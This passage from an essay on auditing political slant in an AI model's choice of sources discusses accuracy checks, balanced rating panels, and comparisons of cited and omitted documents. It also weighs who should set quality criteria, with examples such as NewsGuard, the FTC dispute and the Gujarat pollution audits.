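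Ratings can be slanted in several ways. Raters may mark a document down because they dislike its conclusion, or the people behind the ratings may be partisan, as The Economist acknowledged about its own measures. A rating may also reward things that money buys, such as a legal department or a large staff, which one side's publishers have more of.

One side's documents may pass more often because they are better, so unequal pass rates alone are not evidence that a criterion is slanted. To tell the difference, the auditor has to compare the rating with something else.

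### Checking the rating against accuracy

Jung and colleagues propose replacing a list of controls with an estimate of the risk that a decision is meant to address. They examined 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2011. Police search people to find weapons, so the researchers used all the available information to estimate each person's chance of carrying one. Among people with the same estimated risk, Black and Hispanic people were more likely to be searched than white people. The gap was substantially larger than in a standard regression with every control. The method also tests how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to change the result.

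An auditor could use factual accuracy in place of weapons. Checkers who don't know a document's rating or its side would check a sample of claims from both passing and failing documents. In the example above, they would find that at least 31 per cent of side A's passing documents are weak (11 of 36) and at least 34 per cent of side B's failing documents are good (13 of 38). If there were no such errors in the other direction, the auditor could conclude that the rating treats side B more harshly and estimate the slant from the accuracy checks instead.

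This check works less well for sources than for searches. An officer either finds a weapon or doesn't, and Jung and colleagues limit their method to decisions with a clearly measurable objective. A document can have accurate facts and a poor argument, or a useful argument with one wrong figure. The check can therefore show that a rating misjudges accuracy, but not that it misjudges the other things people mean by quality.

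The economist Gary Becker suggested a simpler test, which looks only at favourable decisions. If a bank's black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers do, the bank may be demanding more of black applicants. Similarly, if the documents the assistant cites from side B are more accurate than those it cites from side A, it may be holding side B to a higher standard.

Averages can mislead here, though. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. The white applicants have either a 95 or a 50 per cent chance, and the black applicants either a 99 or a 50 per cent chance. The bank applies the same rule to everybody, but its black borrowers repay more often, which makes it look biased against black applicants. An assistant with a single accuracy threshold would look biased against side B in the same way if side B's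 best documents were more accurate than side A's. So the auditor should compare documents of similar accuracy rather than each side's average.

### Checking the rating with a balanced panel

An auditor who worries that experts lean to one side can ask a politically balanced group of ordinary people to rate the same sources. Suppose the experts' rating passes 36 documents from side A and 12 from side B. If raters who support side A pass the same numbers, but raters who support side B pass 12 from side A and 36 from side B, a panel with equal numbers of each would pass about 24 from each side, and the slant of 25 points would return. If both groups pass 36 from side A and 12 from side B, the experts' politics is a poor explanation for the gap.

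Mosleh and colleagues (2024) made this kind of check in a study of American Twitter users. They found that conservative users shared more news from low-quality sites, whether experts or politically balanced groups of laypeople judged the sites. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* also used both kinds of judge and found that people who followed politicians and other public figures with poor records for accuracy shared news from lower-quality outlets, by either group's ratings.

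Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes instead of experts. Users of X flag misleading posts through this system, and a flag counts only if a diverse range of users agree. Posts by Republicans received 2.3 times as many flags as posts by Democrats, even though Republicans were not meaningfully over-represented on the site.

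These results count against the claim that partisan fact-checkers invented the difference in quality. They don't show that every expert rating is fair, since they cover misinformation on American social media, where the worst sites are very bad. A dispute over policy articles may involve much smaller differences. Laypeople may also know many outlets only by reputation, so a balanced panel can repeat a shared prejudice against small or unfamiliar publishers, which only the accuracy check could detect.

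### When one side's faults count for more

People can apply a criterion unevenly even if it is neutral, accurate and fixed in advance. American courts have dealt with this problem in jury selection, where lawyers may use peremptory challenges to remove some potential jurors without giving a reason. In Batson v. Kentucky (1986), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using these challenges to remove people because of their race. A prosecutor suspected of doing so must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

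People can easily find a neutral reason for a biased choice. Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, asked participants to act as the prosecutor and choose which of two potential jurors to remove. One juror was familiar with police misconduct, and the other was sceptical about statistics. The experimenters varied which of the two was black. Participants were more likely to remove a juror when that juror was black, but they rarely mentioned race. According to the law article *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, 96 per cent gave one of the two neutral characteristics as their most important reason.

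Those reasons were all true, since the juror really was familiar with police misconduct or sceptical about statistics. Checking them would therefore not have revealed the bias, which became visible only because other participants saw the same juror presented as a different race.

Courts can't rerun jury selection with the races swapped, so they compare the jurors a prosecutor removed with those the prosecutor accepted. The Supreme Court relied on this comparison in Miller-El v. Dretke (2005). If a prosecutor claims to have removed a black juror for having doubts about the death penalty, but accepted white jurors with the same doubts, the stated reason is probably not the real one.

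The same comparison gives a test for citations. When a developer says the assistant left out a document from side B because of some fault, the auditor checks whether the assistant cited documents from side A that have the same fault. The auditor can do this without rating the documents' overall quality or knowing how the model made its choice.

Fixing the criteria in advance is most useful against a developer who defends each omission separately. Suppose there are ten common faults, such as an anonymous author, an old date or a missing list of sources, and each appears independently in a fifth of the documents on both sides. About 89 per cent of documents will have at least one fault (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The developer can then name a true fault in about 40 of the 45 side B documents the assistant left out, but about 13 of the 15 side A documents it cited will also have one.

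The auditor can also test a single reason. Suppose 16 of the 50 documents on each side are anonymous, and the developer says the assistant avoids anonymous articles.

| | Cited from side A | Cited from side B |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous documents | 6 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Documents with a named author | 9 of 34 | 5 of 34 |

The assistant did cite 6 anonymous documents, but all of them came from side A. If it had picked 6 anonymous documents at random, this would have happened less than 1 per cent of the time. The 9 to 5 split among documents with named authors could easily be chance. Anonymous documents contribute 15 of the 25 points of slant, so most of the slant arises under the rule that was supposed to explain it.

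A developer can try to avoid a comparison by combining reasons, just as a prosecutor can justify removing a juror by saying that the juror was young, was unemployed and avoided eye contact. If the stated fault is "anonymous, more than five years old and without charts", side A may have no document with all three faults to compare. The auditor can prevent this by registering the list of faults in advance and testing each one separately.

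The test also applies to critics and raters. A critic who dismisses a cited report because an industry group paid for it should also dismiss similarly funded reports from the other side. If raters pass anonymous documents from one side and fail those from the other, the auditor can find this in their score sheets, even if blinding was supposed to prevent it.

A criterion can pass the test and still be unfair. Duke Power's diploma rule, even if applied with perfect consistency, would have excluded people for a reason that had little to do with the job.

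### Matching the remedy to the objection

| Objection | Would an earlier date help? | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone chose the criterion after seeing the result | Yes | Registration |
| Someone predicted the result from public ratings | Only if it came before the ratings | A rule that requires reading each document, the same rule for every question, and declared forecasts |
| The rating is harsher on one side than its documents deserve | No | Accuracy checks and a balanced panel |
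| The assistant excuses faults on one side | No | Comparison of omitted and cited documents with the same fault |

Applying the same criterion to every question makes it less useful to predict which sources it will favour, because a criterion that helps a developer on one topic may hurt it on another. Requiring peer review, for example, might favour sources that support restrictions on meat, but also sources that support genetically modified crops, which many campaigners for those restrictions oppose. This protection fails if a rating is harsher on the same political camp on every topic, so the accuracy check is also needed.

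None of these remedies can change what a party already knows. If one party alone chooses the criterion from public ratings, readers should assume it knew which sources would pass, even if the plan is dated before the audit.

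## Who should set the criteria?

An interested party can register a slanted criterion in advance, so a preregistered plan is more convincing when someone else chose the criterion or helped choose it. The candidates are developers, auditors, rating firms and standards bodies, governments, the public, and the two sides working together. The ideal candidate would know enough about sources to write a workable rule, have nothing to gain from the result, and have authority that both sides accept, but none of these candidates meets all three requirements.

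### Developers

Developers know best how their assistants find and choose pages, but most of what they have published about political even-handedness concerns the wording of answers, not the choice of sources. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells the assistant to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, but gives no test for deciding which sources are reliable. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation of political bias, which used about 500 prompts, left out web search because search relies on separate systems for finding and selecting sources.

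Anthropic published its own test a month later. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests for the same task from opposing political viewpoints, and measures whether a model helps equally with both. An assistant could do well on this test and still take 15 of its 20 sources from side A.

Google's guidelines for its search raters, who judge expertise and trustworthiness, come closest to a standard for sources. But Google says these ratings do not directly change a page's position in the results, so the guidelines describe what Google wants its systems to rank highly rather than the rule those systems apply.

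An auditor could not use any of these documents to decide which of 100 documents on meat consumption should pass. A developer could write a rule for this, but it would then be assessing its own product. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give examples of companies controlling criticism of their products: Google dismissed researchers on its AI team who had criticised large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

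Borrowing an outsider's standard does not solve the problem. Raji and colleagues note that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if true, the claim did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces.

### Auditors and the people who pay them

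Even an outside auditor with no product to defend may want to please a client. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly selected about half of 473 factories and changed this arrangement for two years. They assigned the auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

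Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new arrangement, they were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, so it can't show which change mattered most. It also tested how auditors applied a standard, not how they set one. The government had already fixed the pollution limits, so the auditors could distort only the readings. An auditor of citations who both writes and applies the quality criterion can distort the criterion as well as the results. If a developer pays the auditor and the threshold for slant is 10 points, readers should be suspicious of a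 result of 9.

Auditors in other fields seldom write their own criteria. Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care, and found that nearly all had specific standards for what the auditor must check. For example, an auditor who inspects a farm for an organic label applies a federal standard. AI audits often lack such standards. Under the EU's rules for auditing large online platforms, for instance, auditors select their precise methods after a risk analysis, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024).

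That paper proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor applies public, standardised criteria and publishes at least some of the results. The auditor counts as independent if it has no contract with the company, or if the company pays it under strict safeguards. The criteria must be precise enough for the auditor to say clearly whether the system meets each one. The paper also cites an international accounting standard under which suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

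A rule requiring peer review would be easy to understand and apply reliably, but the two sides would argue about whether it is relevant, complete and neutral. The accounting standard is useful for checking a proposed criterion, but not for deciding who should propose it.

Auditors who take no money from developers can have incentives of their own. An academic or journalist may get more attention for finding a slant than for finding none. Paying auditors from a central pool would not remove that incentive, so the argument for having different people write and apply the criterion holds for these auditors too.

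### Rating firms and standards bodies

Rating firms have already done much of the work of writing criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine tests, and a site gets all or none of the points for each one.

| Test | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish significant false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 |
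| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its authors and gives details about them | 5 |

Some of these tests leave little to judgement. An established site, for example, generally has to publish at least one correction a year to pass the corrections test. The 22-point test leaves much more to judgement, since it depends on whether, in NewsGuard's opinion, visitors risk being significantly misled on important topics. NewsGuard also lists repeated publication of false content as a reason to fail the 18-point test, so a site can lose 40 points on a single judgement. A site that lost those 40 points and passed everything else would score 60, which is just enough for NewsGuard to call it "credible with exceptions".

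Conservative critics say NewsGuard's ratings are partisan. Newsmax, a television network friendly to Donald Trump, has a score of 20. Its spokesman says that Steven Brill, a NewsGuard co-founder, is a Democratic activist and donor who set up the company to deprive conservative media of advertising, according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 2024 that NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a "free pass".

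NewsGuard replies that it applies the same tests to every site, that several editors review each rating, and that it contacts a site before publishing any criticism. It also publishes complaints from the sites it rates. Brill's co-founder, Gordon Crovitz, is a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal, whose editorial page is conservative.

The scores of well-known outlets don't fit a simple charge of bias. Truthdig's opinion piece *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* repeats several scores that the Journal had published. The conservative National Review has 92.5, CNN 80, Fox News 69.5 and the liberal channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, 49.5.

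Readers can partly work out the reasons for these scores from the weights in the table. Fox News lost 30.5 points and MS NOW lost 50.5. A site can lose either total only if it fails the 18-point test on gathering information responsibly and passes the 22-point test on false content, so both channels must have done this. MS NOW lost its additional 20 points on the lesser tests. Newsmax lost 80 points, which is possible only if it failed both of the main tests.

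But a handful of famous outlets is not a fair sample. In the earlier audit of search results on LGBTIQ+ issues, right-leaning content tended to have lower NewsGuard scores. Only an independent check of the content's accuracy could show whether those scores were justified.

An auditor who relies on a rating firm must still choose which one, and the choice can affect which outlets pass. Fox News passes and MS NOW fails at NewsGuard's usual pass mark of 60, but MS NOW passes and Fox News fails at a pass mark of 0.55 on Lin and colleagues' combined scale. NewsGuard's criteria also apply to whole sites, not individual articles.

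NewsGuard takes no money from the sites it rates, which avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But it licenses its ratings to AI companies, so if one of those companies were audited, its own supplier would have written the standard. NewsGuard's workload is also a concern. It covers more than 35,000 sources, aims to review every site at least once a year, and says it has hired some 50 journalists as analysts. If those figures describe the same period, each analyst has about 700 sources to review a year.

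Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, launched the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), and more than a hundred organisations and experts, many from the news industry, helped draft its standard. The European Committee for Standardization published it in 2019. A news outlet answers questions about matters such as its ownership, editorial rules and handling of complaints, publishes the answers, and can then hire an outside certifier to check them.

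The JTI standard draws on more than one company's judgement and avoids ruling on whether particular stories are true, so it is harder to accuse of taking sides. But outlets have to volunteer and usually bear the cost, so a missing certificate may only mean that a small publisher had no time to apply. Outlets also choose their certifier, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. And an outlet with excellent procedures can still publish a bad article. An auditor could use the standard to define terms such as "corrections policy", but would be unwise to pass or fail sources based on whether they are certified.

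### The FTC's dispute with NewsGuard

The charge of bias against NewsGuard has become a legal dispute. In May 2025 the FTC demanded the company's records while investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had colluded to withhold advertising from certain publishers. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the FTC to cancel the demand, calling it retaliation for its ratings. Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, replied in March 2026 that NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with such demands outstanding. He argued that the others had not engaged in the same speech, so the FTC would have sent NewsGuard a demand whatever it thought of the company's ratings. But the recipients included other rating organisations, so the breadth of the investigation does not by itself rule out hostility to ratings.

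NewsGuard had sued the FTC in February. In April the agency withdrew its demand, saying a settlement with three advertising companies had removed the need for the records. FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars one of them, the media-buying arm of WPP, for ten years from directing advertising in the United States according to journalistic standards set by a third party, unless an advertiser expressly asks it to. The company agreed to the order without admitting wrongdoing.

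NewsGuard says FTC orders keep it from selling its ratings to agencies. A federal judge denied the company a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). NewsGuard appealed, and on 6 October 2026 the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about what harm the company had suffered (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

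The orders cover advertising, not AI assistants or audits of them. But the FTC alleges that competitors broke the law by agreeing on common standards for where to advertise. If rival AI developers agreed to exclude the same outlets based on one firm's ratings, they might face a similar accusation. An auditor who used those ratings only to measure citations would not be asking anyone to exclude an outlet, so the risk should be smaller.

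### Governments

A government can set standards for what it buys. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

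The order does not define what makes information reliable, so an auditor could not use it to rate documents. Its approach to disclosure is more useful, because it lets vendors show they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions, specifications or evaluations. On the same basis, agencies could ask vendors for a written standard for selecting sources.

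A government that judges the quality of news for everyone, not only for its own purchases, faces a free-speech objection. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce third parties into suppressing speech the officials dislike. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026) adds that other 2024 rulings recognised private companies' right to exercise editorial judgement over online content. That right could protect a rating firm's scores and perhaps a developer's choice of sources.

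A recent case shows why critics might distrust an official standard. In November 2026 a federal judge stopped the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from conducting early reviews of the broadcast licences of ABC's television stations. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she found the reviews were retaliation for satire, commentary and news coverage. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences over its editorial decisions.

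In Common Dreams' *Free Speech Advocates Say Ruling Against FCC Carries Lesson for Media Outlets*, Seth Stern of the Freedom of the Press Foundation says that even officials who act in good faith can't judge journalism without letting politics cloud their judgement. His claim goes further than the case itself, which concerned punishment and not a published standard that applied to everyone. But an assistant's critics only need to suspect political motives to reject an official criterion, and each new administration could rewrite the criterion.

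Governments can still help without judging news. They can supply official figures for accuracy checks, require developers to publish their standards, and pay for audits without controlling them. New York City's law on hiring software, which requires an independent bias audit, is a partial model. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* derives detailed audit criteria from that requirement.

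### The public

Ordinary people have a claim to set the criteria because they rely on the answers. In two preregistered studies, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked almost 2,000 Americans how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted them. The sites included mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites, and sites that published blatantly false stories.

Democrats trusted mainstream outlets more than Republicans did, but both groups trusted them far more than the other sites. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. This suggests that a balanced panel can produce sensible ratings without giving either party control.

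The test was fairly easy, though, because the list ran from major newspapers to fabricated news. A high correlation across that range doesn't show that laypeople could rank 100 policy documents of middling quality. The ratings also became much less accurate when the researchers left out people who didn't know a site. Many participants evidently distrusted sites because they were unfamiliar, which would count against small publishers.

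A panel may be better at choosing a criterion than at rating documents. Its members could hear arguments from both sides and decide, for example, whether a policy article needs peer review or only a source for each factual claim, without having to recognise any publisher. The organisers would have to balance the panel by members' views on the question itself, because supporters of the same party may disagree about restricting meat.

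### Opponents working together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. They agree in advance on the method and on what each side's theory predicts, often with a neutral arbiter's help, and publish the results jointly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice as an alternative to exchanges of hostile articles.

Daniel Kahneman took part in an adversarial collaboration himself. In 2010 he and a colleague had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising once income reaches about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit. He and Kahneman reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and in 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. They concluded that the questions in the earlier study had measured unhappiness better than happiness. Opponents have good reason to look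 for such flaws in each other's measures, and a developer and a critic would have the same reason to look for them in a quality criterion.

Agreeing on a test does not guarantee that anyone will concede. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested two theories of consciousness using predictions their supporters had approved beforehand, and collected brain data from 256 people. The results contradicted some predictions of both theories, but each theory's supporters continued to defend it. An audit might end the same way, but neutral readers could still compare the result with what each party had agreed to.

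Opponents who cannot agree on a criterion could take turns striking candidates from a list. The three invented criteria in the earlier table gave slants of 0, 25 and 35 points. The critic would strike the one that gave 0 and the developer the one that gave 35, leaving the one that gave 25.

The method offers some protection even when one side knows much more than the other. Suppose the earlier model, where the true slant is 10 points, has five independent criteria. A developer who could predict every result and choose any one criterion would report 3 points on average. If the developer strikes two criteria, and a critic who can't predict any of the results then strikes two at random, the remaining criterion gives about 7 points on average. If the critic strikes first, the average is about 5. If both sides can predict the results, they strike from opposite ends and leave the middle criterion,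 which is right on average.

Striking fails if one side controls the list, because it can fill the list with variants of its favourite criterion. The middle criterion may also be poor. Many questions have more than two positions, so a bargain between two parties can ignore everyone else.

### A division of labour

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentive | Legitimacy | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How its system selects pages | To clear its product | Low among its critics | Tests of answers more than of sources |
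| Auditor | Measurement | To please a client or find something striking | Depends on who pays | False readings in Gujarat until the incentives changed |
| Rating firm | News sites | To keep its customers, including AI companies | Disputed | Detailed public criteria for whole sites |
| Standards body | Publishers' procedures | To get publishers to take part | Broad, but close to the news industry | Certifies procedures, not articles |
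| Government | Official data | To favour coverage it likes | Strong for its own purchases, weak for judging news | Principles without a test for sources |
| Balanced panel | Familiar outlets | Little personal stake | High if the selection is fair | Close to fact-checkers on 60 sites |
| Opponents together | Each other's weak points | Opposed, so partly self-correcting | High among those who take part | Can expose bad measures, but may not settle the dispute |

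Since the candidates have different strengths, the safest arrangement gives each a limited job:

1. The developer publishes the standard its assistant uses to select sources.
2. A body that neither side controls proposes a quality criterion for the audit.
3. Critics from both sides may object, and the body answers them before adopting a final version.
4. A separate organisation holds the sealed questions and releases them only when the criterion is final.

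An auditor whom neither side chose then collects the citations and applies the criterion. The body would also have to make the other choices in the audit plan, such as the baseline and the threshold.

With two published standards, the auditor can calculate the slant twice and learn more than either result would show alone.

| Slant under the developer's standard | Slant under the body's criterion | Likely explanation |
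|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | Quality explains the gap on both standards |
| Near zero | Large | The assistant follows the developer's standard, but the two standards treat the sides differently |
| Large | Near zero | The assistant does not follow the developer's standard, though the body's criterion explains the gap |
| Large | Large | Neither standard explains the gap |

When the developer's standard gives zero and the body's criterion gives 25 points, the parties can argue about the difference between two written rules, and the developer can't claim afterwards that it meant a different rule. If the developer's published standard is too vague to apply, such as "prefer reliable sources", the auditor should report that the assistant has no testable standard and use only the body's criterion.

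The round of objections is meant to catch mistakes that the body's members share. Official tests can miss important problems for years. Raji and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards institute, did not measure demographic differences in its regular facial recognition tests until outside researchers drew attention to them. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

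Critics could use the consultation round to delay an audit indefinitely, so the round needs a deadline. Each objector should have to name a specific fault and propose a better rule, and the body should publish its reply. A critic who took part and said nothing about a rule will have trouble calling it absurd after the result. It is less fair to hold silence against a small campaign group that never heard about the consultation, so the body should invite such groups directly and pay for their time if necessary.

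If a separate organisation holds the audit questions, the body that sets the criteria can't tailor them to the questions, but it can still favour one political camp on every topic. The organisation holding the questions could also pick topics on which an assistant is likely to look good or bad. Drawing the questions at random from a published list would limit that power. A leak of the questions to the assistant's developer would ruin the audit, so the organisation should record everyone who has seen them.

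The way the body is paid could undermine all these separations. If the developer pays it directly and can decline to hire it again, the body has the same incentive as Gujarat's auditors under the old arrangement. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with auditors assigned at random and paid fees that don't depend on the results. Someone would still have to run the fund and re-rate a sample of the documents to check the auditors' work.

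The hardest decision is who appoints the body. A government's opponents may distrust a body that the government appoints, and the AI industry's critics will distrust one chosen by the industry. Each side could strike names from a long list of candidates, but somebody has to draw up the list. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* cites the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase for this problem, the "regress of mistrust", in which doubts about a company become doubts about its auditors, who then need auditors of their own.

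Publishing the documents' ratings, stance labels and citations after the audit would also let readers who distrust the body's choice of criterion apply their own to the same data. However, they would be choosing theirs after seeing the result.
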